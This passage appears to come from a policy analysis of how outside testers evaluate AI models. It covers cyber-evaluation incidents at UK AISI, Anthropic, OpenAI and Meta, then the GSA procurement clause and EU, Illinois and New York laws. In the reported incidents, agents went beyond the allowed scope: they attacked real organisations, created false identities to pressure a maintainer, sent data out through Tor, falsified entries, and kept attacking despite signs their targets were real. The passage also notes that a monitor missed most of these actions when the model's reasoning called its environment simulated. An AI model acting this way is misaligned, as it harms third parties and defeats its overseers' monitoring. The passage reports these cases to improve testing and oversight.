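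The case for a live network is weaker. UK AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. An offline test may underrate a model that relies on what it can look up. But AISI already restricted network traffic in all its other evaluations, and most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations ran offline. A tester can often supply the tools in advance or allow only the sites a task needs. These limits mainly block routes the tester did not foresee, which are the most likely to lead to someone else's systems.

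A buyer testing whether an agent resists prompt injection will usually want the filters on, and can use simulated mail and websites to avoid the risk to outsiders. If the test runs in a live account, a successful injection could make the agent send real emails.

### UK AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents practise attacks. Staff ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

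In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. Because the runs influenced one another, the nine affected Mythos 5 runs out of 43 don't give a reliable failure rate. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

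The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the evaluation itself, so the activity had already gone on for up to three days.

AISI partly blames its own set-up. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also went out of bounds in some correctly configured runs. A week before the alert, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is less serious than attacking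 strangers, but the finding was a good reason to monitor runs live.

In its report, AISI promised finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

### Irregular's test environment

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients, and all three companies disclosed incidents in environments that Irregular operated.

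Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed published account. It explains that Anthropic's prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew until July. It later found a fourth case in an environment built by the same partner.

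| Model under test | Who configured the test | Who was harmed | Who told them, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | No resulting harm found; agents targeted GitHub users and others | AISI, with GitHub's help, after 28 July |
| Opus 4.7 | Irregular, with Anthropic's prompt | A company with the same name as the fictional target: credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Anthropic, from 27 July |
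| Mythos 5 | Irregular, with Anthropic's prompt | 15 systems ran a malicious package; the agent entered a security company's database | Anthropic, from 27 July |
| Internal research model | Irregular, with Anthropic's prompt | A company whose web application the agent broke into | Anthropic, from 27 July |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Irregular, with Anthropic's prompt | Third parties whose systems the agent broke into | Anthropic, after finding the case in August |

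Anthropic started its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations, though at first it could reach only two of the organisations. Neither had noticed anything.

That review covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January case involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across it while assembling transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An outside tester without such records, or the means to search them, might never have learned that its agents had harmed anyone.

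Meta disclosed its incident in the week after Anthropic's first disclosure. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular traced Meta's incident to the same problem with the environment, and OpenAI reported a separate incident on 4 August. *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports that models from all three developers compromised outside organisations. Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", meaning that the model did not break out of a sealed environment, though the distinction matters little to a company whose data an agent took.

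Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. It withdrew part of that explanation in September, after its researchers reread the Mythos 5 transcript and reran the model from various points in it. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also concluded that leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 had been a mistake. These findings affect who should bear the cost, because an open network is a fault in the test set-up, whereas the developer is largely responsible for a model that keeps attacking despite signs that its target is real.

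### The pause and the conditions for resuming

Anthropic soon restarted its internal cyber evaluations, but outside cyber testing of its unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reports. Because of the incidents, the public also lost some independent scrutiny of those models. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had resumed the outside testing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These conditions come close to published contract terms:

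- By default, the test runs in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone verifies this before each evaluation.
- Before the test, the model itself tries to escape, under close human supervision, and the tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction even if someone has left the connection open.
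- A live monitor that knows the scope of the test alerts a person and ends any run that goes beyond it.

The conditions address the faults that Anthropic and AISI found, but they also give the developer more influence over outside tests. If a tester of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This precaution is reasonable, but a developer could also use it to delay an unwelcome test.

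### What METR and Redwood could check at OpenAI

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review began in OpenAI's cyber evaluations. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another got onto the internet, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour.

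METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

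OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a second, partly overlapping set of 1,196 that covered nearly all the agents on the message board. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have seen fewer than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually reviewed.

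The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Their agreement also excluded examining how far the security breach went, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, and whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. A company that wanted to know whether it had also been attacked would have to rely on OpenAI.

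Some transcripts were incomplete, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR kept the right to state whether important redactions remained unexplained, and it reported none. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced how it wrote the report, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National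 Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for severe incidents.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

### What a testing agreement has to settle

Outside access varies widely between companies, countries and individual agreements, according to research by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, summarised in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

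Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the network, so the agreement should name one party to check the network and report the result in writing before each evaluation. If a task needs the internet, the agreement should list the permitted destinations.

Someone also has to monitor the test as it runs. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough to do damage before a next-day review. The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's own explanations. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident through one of its after-the-fact monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Network traffic logs should be kept where the agent can't alter them.

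The tester and the developer should each be able to stop a run immediately without the other's consent. The agreement could require a written reason and a date for resuming, to keep a developer from using this power to end an embarrassing test. The agent also needs a way to stop, since the early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Victims may learn of a breach only if the tester or developer tells them. The deadline for notice should therefore run from the first credible sign of a breach, and neither party should need the other's permission to notify victims. The agreement must also define who counts as a victim. In July, Anthropic notified three organisations and the staff of the public registry that had hosted the malicious package, but the package had run on 15 systems.

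Anthropic's published conditions leave out notice to victims, insurance and compensation. In its July post, Anthropic said it was working with two of the affected organisations to repair the damage, but did not say who was paying. It also said it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which falls short of accepting liability.

A sensible division of liability would make each party pay for what it controls. The tester would be liable for the network it configures, and the developer for false statements in its prompts and for dangerous behaviour it knew about but did not disclose. This would only divide liability between the two of them, because the victims are not party to the agreement and general liability law governs their claims.

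Unlimited liability could drive small testers and non-profits out of the field, leaving the work to firms as well funded as Irregular, which raised $80 million in 2025. Capping the tester's share of losses and having the developer cover the rest would avoid that. The tester's insurance would also have to cover attacks by an agent that the tester had instructed to attack something, because an exclusion for deliberate acts could otherwise prevent a payout.

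## United States federal procurement: the GSA clause and its drafts

Buyers can also secure a right to test an AI product by writing it into the purchase contract. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has done this for products built on large language models. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. It allows but does not require the government to run automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness. In GSA's drafts, the heaviest penalty applied to political bias, not to weak defences against attack.

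### Three versions in seven months

GSA issued the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. It then received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It issued the third version on 28 September.

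That version is a class deviation, so GSA's contracting officers use the new wording now and formal rulemaking comes later. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, by GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026), a deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or adopts it as regulation. Contracting officers may add new terms to an existing contract only if the contractor gets something in return ("appropriate consideration"). An agency that bought an AI product before October may therefore have to bargain for the right to test it.

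| Term | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All those for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model will process government data | Those in which the model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| Suspension of use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap left for each contracting officer to fill in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
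| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days |
| Contractor's duty regarding its suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence | Best efforts to vet them |

The narrower coverage also affects testing. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause is automatically removed from a contract if the model's functions are "incidental or ancillary" to what the government is buying. That also removes any right to test under the clause. Yet a minor AI feature can give an attacker a serious way in. If a project-management product summarises incoming documents, someone can plant instructions in them, even if the summaries are a small part of the purchase.

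### Who may test, and with what access

The March draft of the GSA clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the right to test to "the Government", which it defined as any entity entitled to buy through GSA. It didn't mention independent testers, but it let authorised government contractors use the product, so an agency could probably have hired a testing firm. The buyer would have chosen the tester, the tests and what to publish without needing the developer's agreement.

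The draft allowed automated assessments, at any time, of the product "as deployed and configured for government users". This version, with its filters on and its real connections in place, is the one a buyer most needs to know about. The draft required the contractor to supply the tools and interfaces for running the tests. It also overrode any conflicting terms of the contractor or its suppliers. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a tester who made such attempts might otherwise lose access.

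This was mostly black-box access, but the draft also required any product that reasoned in steps, retrieved documents or acted as an agent to provide a summary of those steps, including where it had found its material. Someone testing for prompt injection could use this summary to see whether an agent had read the planted text and what it did next. The final clause keeps a version of this requirement. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the summary covers the steps that the product records, but not the model's internal reasoning. The government can get the summary through a programming interface, so an automated test could collect it.

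FedScoop quotes the final clause's right to run automated assessments but doesn't report whether the contractor must still supply the interfaces. An agency planning a test should check the clause for this, because a right to test is much less useful if the tester has to enter each attempt by hand.

### Whether the attacks may adapt

The March draft listed bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors that the government might choose, but it did not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. The final clause has the same list, which is broad enough to include resistance to attack, but an agency could also fully exercise its rights by running only a fixed set of questions.

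The draft referred to the government's "own benchmarks", which suggests a static test set, but it didn't forbid revising the tests in response to the product. The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, complained that the June draft set no limits on scope, frequency or method. A program that attacks the product and learns from each reply would seem to qualify as an automated assessment.

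The wording fits human attackers less well. Excluding them could be a real loss, since human contestants as a group did better than the automated search in the retest of twelve defences. Under the March draft, an agency might have avoided the problem by relying on its ordinary licence, which allowed its staff and contractors to use the product for "any lawful Government purpose". Trying to break a product to judge its safety is arguably such a purpose.

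The March draft also left out several practical terms that an adaptive test needs. It did not specify how many attempts a tester could make or who would pay for the usage. An attacker allowed 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios, as in the retest, could run the agent up to 64,000 times. The draft also gave the agency no express right to a copy of the product connected to simulated accounts, where a successful injection couldn't send real emails. However, it protected the tester's access by making the government's licence to use the product irrevocable for the length of the contract. A developer that closed the account over suspicious activity would probably have put the contractor in breach.

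Another provision in that draft would have barred the product from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's or supplier's "discretionary policies", without requiring anyone to retrain the model. A filter that blocked requests for hacking tools under the developer's own policy might therefore have breached the contract, while a refusal trained into the model could have stayed. This would have made jailbreak tests hard to interpret, because they need an agreed list of requests that the product should refuse, and much of that list would have been in dispute. The provision would not have affected tests of prompt injection, where the attacker isn't the user.

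### Neutrality tests and attack tests

The clause focuses heavily on bias because Executive Order 14319 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put the order into effect through memorandum M-26-04. According to the Business Software Alliance, the memorandum requires agencies to address both principles in their contracts.

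An earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to complete AI impact assessments, and the March draft of the clause required contractors to supply the information for them. Another, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. The Business Software Alliance said that M-25-22 directs agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate, and argued that GSA had ignored this in its June draft.

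Neutrality tests and attack tests measure different things. A model could give balanced answers about tax policy and still send a user's files to a stranger because a web page contained instructions to do so. In a neutrality test, evaluators ask the model ordinary questions and judge whether the answers are accurate and even-handed. A fixed set of questions can work reasonably well for this if the vendor hasn't trained the model on them, but an attack test needs someone who is trying to make the product fail.

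The two kinds of test become more alike when a user works hard to get a partisan answer. The Business Software Alliance objected that no technical measure can reliably stop users from getting non-neutral replies from a model. The word "unsolicited" in GSA's list partly addresses this objection, since a user who asks for a partisan speech has solicited it. But the word doesn't clarify what counts as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and that different people could read it very differently.

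The drafts also set different penalties for the two kinds of failure. Under the March draft, a contractor would have owed the cost of removing its product only if the agency ended the contract for breach of the unbiased AI principles. A product that followed planted instructions in every test would not have triggered that payment. The agency could have suspended the product, and could perhaps have relied on the contractor's separate duty to protect government data with "reasonable" safeguards. The draft set no failure rate above which safeguards would be unreasonable.

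In September, GSA removed the list of principles and most references to them. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. They must still supply, on request, their methods of testing for compliance with the principles. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* is titled after the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She also noted that the executive order limits what GSA can do.

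FedScoop reports that the 25% cap on removal costs applies after termination for cause, but does not say whether the cause must still involve bias. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000. If a failed attack test can now lead to this payment, the final clause gives agencies a financial remedy that the March draft lacked.

### Undisclosed benchmarks

The March draft didn't require the government to reveal its test questions, data or methods. The government could choose to share the results to help the contractor fix problems. In June, GSA kept the secrecy but added an exception for when the government takes adverse action against the contractor. The Business Software Alliance still objected that companies can't build products to meet a standard they aren't allowed to see, and that each agency might apply a different one. It wanted GSA to rely on widely accepted public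 benchmarks instead.

That argument is strong for neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about what a neutral answer is, so a contractor needs to know which definition the agency is using. The argument is much weaker for attack tests, where the standard can be public ("the agent must not send files to an address the user didn't supply") while the attacks stay secret. Contractors who know the attacks in advance can train the product to resist those and little else, so public benchmarks would bring back the weaknesses of static tests.

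The June exception suits both kinds of test fairly well. A contractor facing a penalty needs enough detail to check that the forbidden action happened and that the test ran on the right version of the product, but it doesn't need to see the attacks the agency plans to use next.

The March draft went further by classifying the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors may not use to train or improve models. This would have kept developers from training on the test, but it might also have kept them from training on a successful attack to fix the weakness. The draft permitted using the data to perform the contract, so a contractor could have argued that repairs were allowed. An agency that wants a flaw repaired should permit training on the attack in writing and reserve new attacks for the retest.

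The draft did not require an agency to publish its test results or share them with other agencies, so two agencies could each have paid to find the same weakness in the same product.

### Contractors and models they do not control

Most companies that sell AI products to the government don't build the underlying model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) based its main objection to the June draft on this. The Coalition, whose members sell through GSA contracts, argued that large developers offer standard terms and won't change them for one customer's government contract. A contractor therefore can't make a developer reveal how it tests its model, fix a weakness or warn of an update, but would be in breach if the developer didn't.

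The Coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors when a developer refused to cooperate, and to accept existing security certificates as proof of due diligence. Alternatively, it suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. Direct negotiation would be a sensible way to get deeper access to the models, since GSA has far more bargaining power than a small software firm. It wouldn't replace tests of each product, because the same model can be much easier or harder to attack depending on the software around it.

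Defence agencies buy heavily through GSA's contracts, but another law may limit how they can use the GSA clause. The Business Software Alliance points to section 1824 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which bars the Pentagon from requiring a clause in subcontracts for commercial products or services unless the clause is on an official list. The limit doesn't bind GSA and won't apply until the Pentagon publishes the list. If the GSA clause isn't on it, a defence agency could probably still test a product it had bought, but could not require the contractor to pass the clause's terms on to the model's developer.

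In September, GSA relaxed the clause so that contractors have to pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The June draft covered everyone in certain roles. Contractors must use best efforts in vetting those subcontractors, but they remain responsible for the result. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that this holds even when the contractor doesn't control the underlying model.

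That allocation is easier to defend for resistance to prompt injection than the Coalition suggests. A contractor can't retrain the model, but it chooses the model, the agent's tools, the documents the agent reads and the actions that need a person's approval. Fixed rules outside the model have held up better against adaptive attackers than training has, and the contractor can write those rules. The objection is stronger for a model's political leanings and factual errors, because the contractor has much less influence over them.

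Existing paperwork may contain little evidence about either. According to Legal 500, contractors can demonstrate due diligence with statements from subcontractors, audit reports and material from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services after a security assessment. Such an assessment can show that a service encrypts its data and controls who logs in. Before treating it as evidence about prompt injection, a buyer should ask which AI functions the assessors attacked, if any, and whether they adapted their attacks.

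### Suspension and time to fix problems

Industry also worried that agencies could end contracts on vague grounds. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that the draft set no deadline for the fix and did not define what counts as failing to make it. The Coalition proposed a deadline of 30 or 60 days. It also objected to the blank left for the cap on removal costs, which kept companies from pricing the risk when they bid.

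GSA filled in the blank but widened the power to suspend use, which both drafts had tied to unresolved performance issues and the final clause lets the government do at any time. An agency can therefore act on a credible report of a new attack before completing its own test. Such a suspension does far less harm to other users than the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, because it stops only the government's use. But the sentence that FedScoop quotes doesn't require the government to give a reason for a suspension or set a condition for ending it, so a contractor could fix the flaw and still not know what result would get its product back into service.

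### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested, and the March draft handled this well. Before replacing a model, a contractor had to make reasonable efforts to give the government side-by-side access to the old and new models, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so even 15 days would have given a prepared agency time for a serious attack test. The agency could have run the same attacks on both models and then developed new ones against the replacement.

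The draft required only "reasonable effort", so a contractor whose supplier withdrew the old model at short notice might have complied without providing any overlap. The draft also let the parties to an individual order revise this paragraph. It gave no such permission for the paragraph on testing, so an agency could have given up its preview of the new model in negotiation, but apparently not its right to test the one in use.

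GSA's June draft required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement responded that contractors often learn of a change only when the developer publishes release notes, and asked GSA to limit the duty to changes contractors knew about or could reasonably discover. FedScoop's account of the final clause covers the seven-day notice of harmful changes but neither the 30-day notice nor side-by-side access. An agency that wants time to run adversarial tests on a replacement model before its staff start using it would do well to specify a date and a number of days in its own order.

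The seven-day notice does not replace retesting, because it applies only to material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make the model less accurate. A developer that rewrites its filters and believes it has improved them does not have to report the change, even though the agency's earlier test no longer applies to the product. In both drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the harmful change. A contractor that never ran adaptive attacks might not have discovered that an update had made them easier, in which case the seven days would not have started.

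MeriTalk reports that contractors must also report security incidents that may affect government data, and material violations of the clause, within 72 hours of discovering them. An injection that got an agent to leak an agency's files would clearly count as an incident. It is less clear that a contractor must report an attack that a researcher has demonstrated on the same product but nobody has used against the government. PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Claude Cowork, and an agency using a product like that would want to know about the attack before someone tried it on real files.

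## Laws and pledges that bring outside evaluators to AI developers

GSA's clause lets an agency test a product it has bought. By then the developer has usually released the underlying model, and each buyer has to arrange its own tests. A law that applies to developers can bring in an outside evaluator earlier, and every buyer can benefit from the result. The European Union, Illinois, California and New York have passed laws that deal with outside evaluation, and developers made further promises in September 2026. Only the European law lets a public authority send evaluators of its own choosing to attack a model. The American laws mostly address whether developers keep their published commitments.

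| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers that sign | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Auditors; developers may opt in | Same developers as Illinois |
| Who picks the evaluator | The Commission, for its own evaluations | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it uses one |
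| Access owed | The model, and source code if requested | "Adequate" access to the model | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | None |
| Outside attack on safeguards | Possible if the Commission orders it | Expected, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| What the public sees | No test results as of right | Summaries, where needed | Summary and redacted audit report | Criteria for verifiers and a register of auditors | How far outside evaluators took part |
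| Maximum penalty for the developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The developer's own staff can do all of this, since the Act's list of technical documents refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing.

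Article 55 doesn't explicitly require attacks to adapt to the model, so a developer that ran a static test set could claim to have tested adversarially. The regulator's best reply would be that a static set no longer reflects the state of the art, and the retest of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues would be good evidence for that.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself. It can do so to judge compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and require the developer to give access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Its request for access must state the reasons and set a deadline. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to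 fine a developer that refuses. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

Under this power, the developer does not choose the tester, which can matter a great deal when one competent attacker succeeds five times as often as another. Article 92 does not stop the experts from revising their attacks as they learn. But it is a power to investigate, so the Commission could go years without evaluating a model. The Act leaves the selection of experts and the conditions of an evaluation to implementing rules. For an attack test, those conditions would need to cover the number of attempts allowed, the state of the safeguards and whether the developer may watch the attacks.

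Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The Code lists 20 business days as a sign that evaluators have had enough time. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

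The commitment on outside evaluators has two exceptions. One applies if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. The other applies if the developer searched early enough and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

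The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified testers. The first could exempt many releases, because developers often bring out small updates to the same model. That exception is risky for attack tests, because a new model may share its predecessor's safeguards and score better on the developer's own tests, yet have weaknesses nobody has looked for. Replaying old attacks would not find them, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed.

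The Code's terms for testing after release suit adaptive attackers better. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure policy, which should normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

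The Code covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak one customer's files would usually fall outside the Code, so a public body that buys an agent needs protection in its contract.

The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI are a voluntary template, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version adopts the AI Act's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity and lets the buyer audit the supplier's compliance. Such an audit can cover how the supplier tested for attacks, but a right to inspect records is weaker than a right to attack the product. GSA's clause is stronger on this point because it expressly mentions automated tests by the government. A European buyer that wants an adaptive test should therefore add a provision for one to the template.

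### What an Illinois auditor has to check

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

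Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess whether safeguards work. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

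An auditor could do all this without prompting the model. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the audit is closer to a confirmatory assessment, which examines how the developer did its own work, than to a robustness assessment.

An audit can still cover attack tests if the developer has promised them in its framework. For example, if a developer promises that outsiders will attack its biology safeguards before every release and revise their attacks as they learn, the auditor has to check that this happened. The Act also penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks, which makes the promise enforceable. But a developer can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. If it promises only to consult outside experts where appropriate, the auditor has very little to check.

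The Act's ban on misleading statements offers a second route. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and this ban is in the section that the auditor checks. Suppose a developer claims, based on a static test set, that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An auditor with the right skills could reasonably want to check whether the claim holds up against new attacks. But the developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. As evidence against static tests accumulates, that defence should become harder to use.

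### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant experience, including experience working with specialists in model safety. The rules don't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

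The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs the model to check a claim about safeguards, but a developer could answer that a compliance audit requires only records.

To protect secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor work on its premises. An auditor can still read documents under these limits, but they would seriously hinder an adaptive attack. Jain and colleagues found that attackers do far worse without a record of their earlier attempts.

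Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The report must include the audit's methodology, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor tested anything.

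The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer may give them a redacted version. The Act gives them no clear right to an unredacted one. Its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, though, because it exempts unredacted reports in their possession from freedom-of-information requests.

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million, so the penalty for a first violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's upper limit is 3%, at least 15 times as large a share. A developer may care more about a critical audit report on its own website than about the Illinois fine.

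### Which failures the state laws leave out

Illinois and New York define catastrophic risk the same way, and the definition excludes most failures that adaptive testers have found. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

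Prompt injections that steal files from individual users would rarely reach that scale. Cyber jailbreaks are harder to classify. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 let the model carry out long hacking tasks, which might fall within the definition if a hacker left the model to work alone. If the hacker directed each step, the misuse would probably not meet the condition about human oversight, even if it did the same damage. A developer could leave that kind of misuse out of its framework, and the auditor would have no reason to examine it.

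Another part of the two state laws' definition bears on the dispute over Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic argued that the bypass Amazon found was minor because other models could identify the same flaws. The definition excludes risks from information that people can get elsewhere in much the same form, but only if it is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like Claude Fable 5. A developer therefore can't excuse a jailbreak by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. It would have to show that the information was already available in, for example, a manual or an ordinary search result. Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, takes competitors' models into account.

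### New York relies on disclosure

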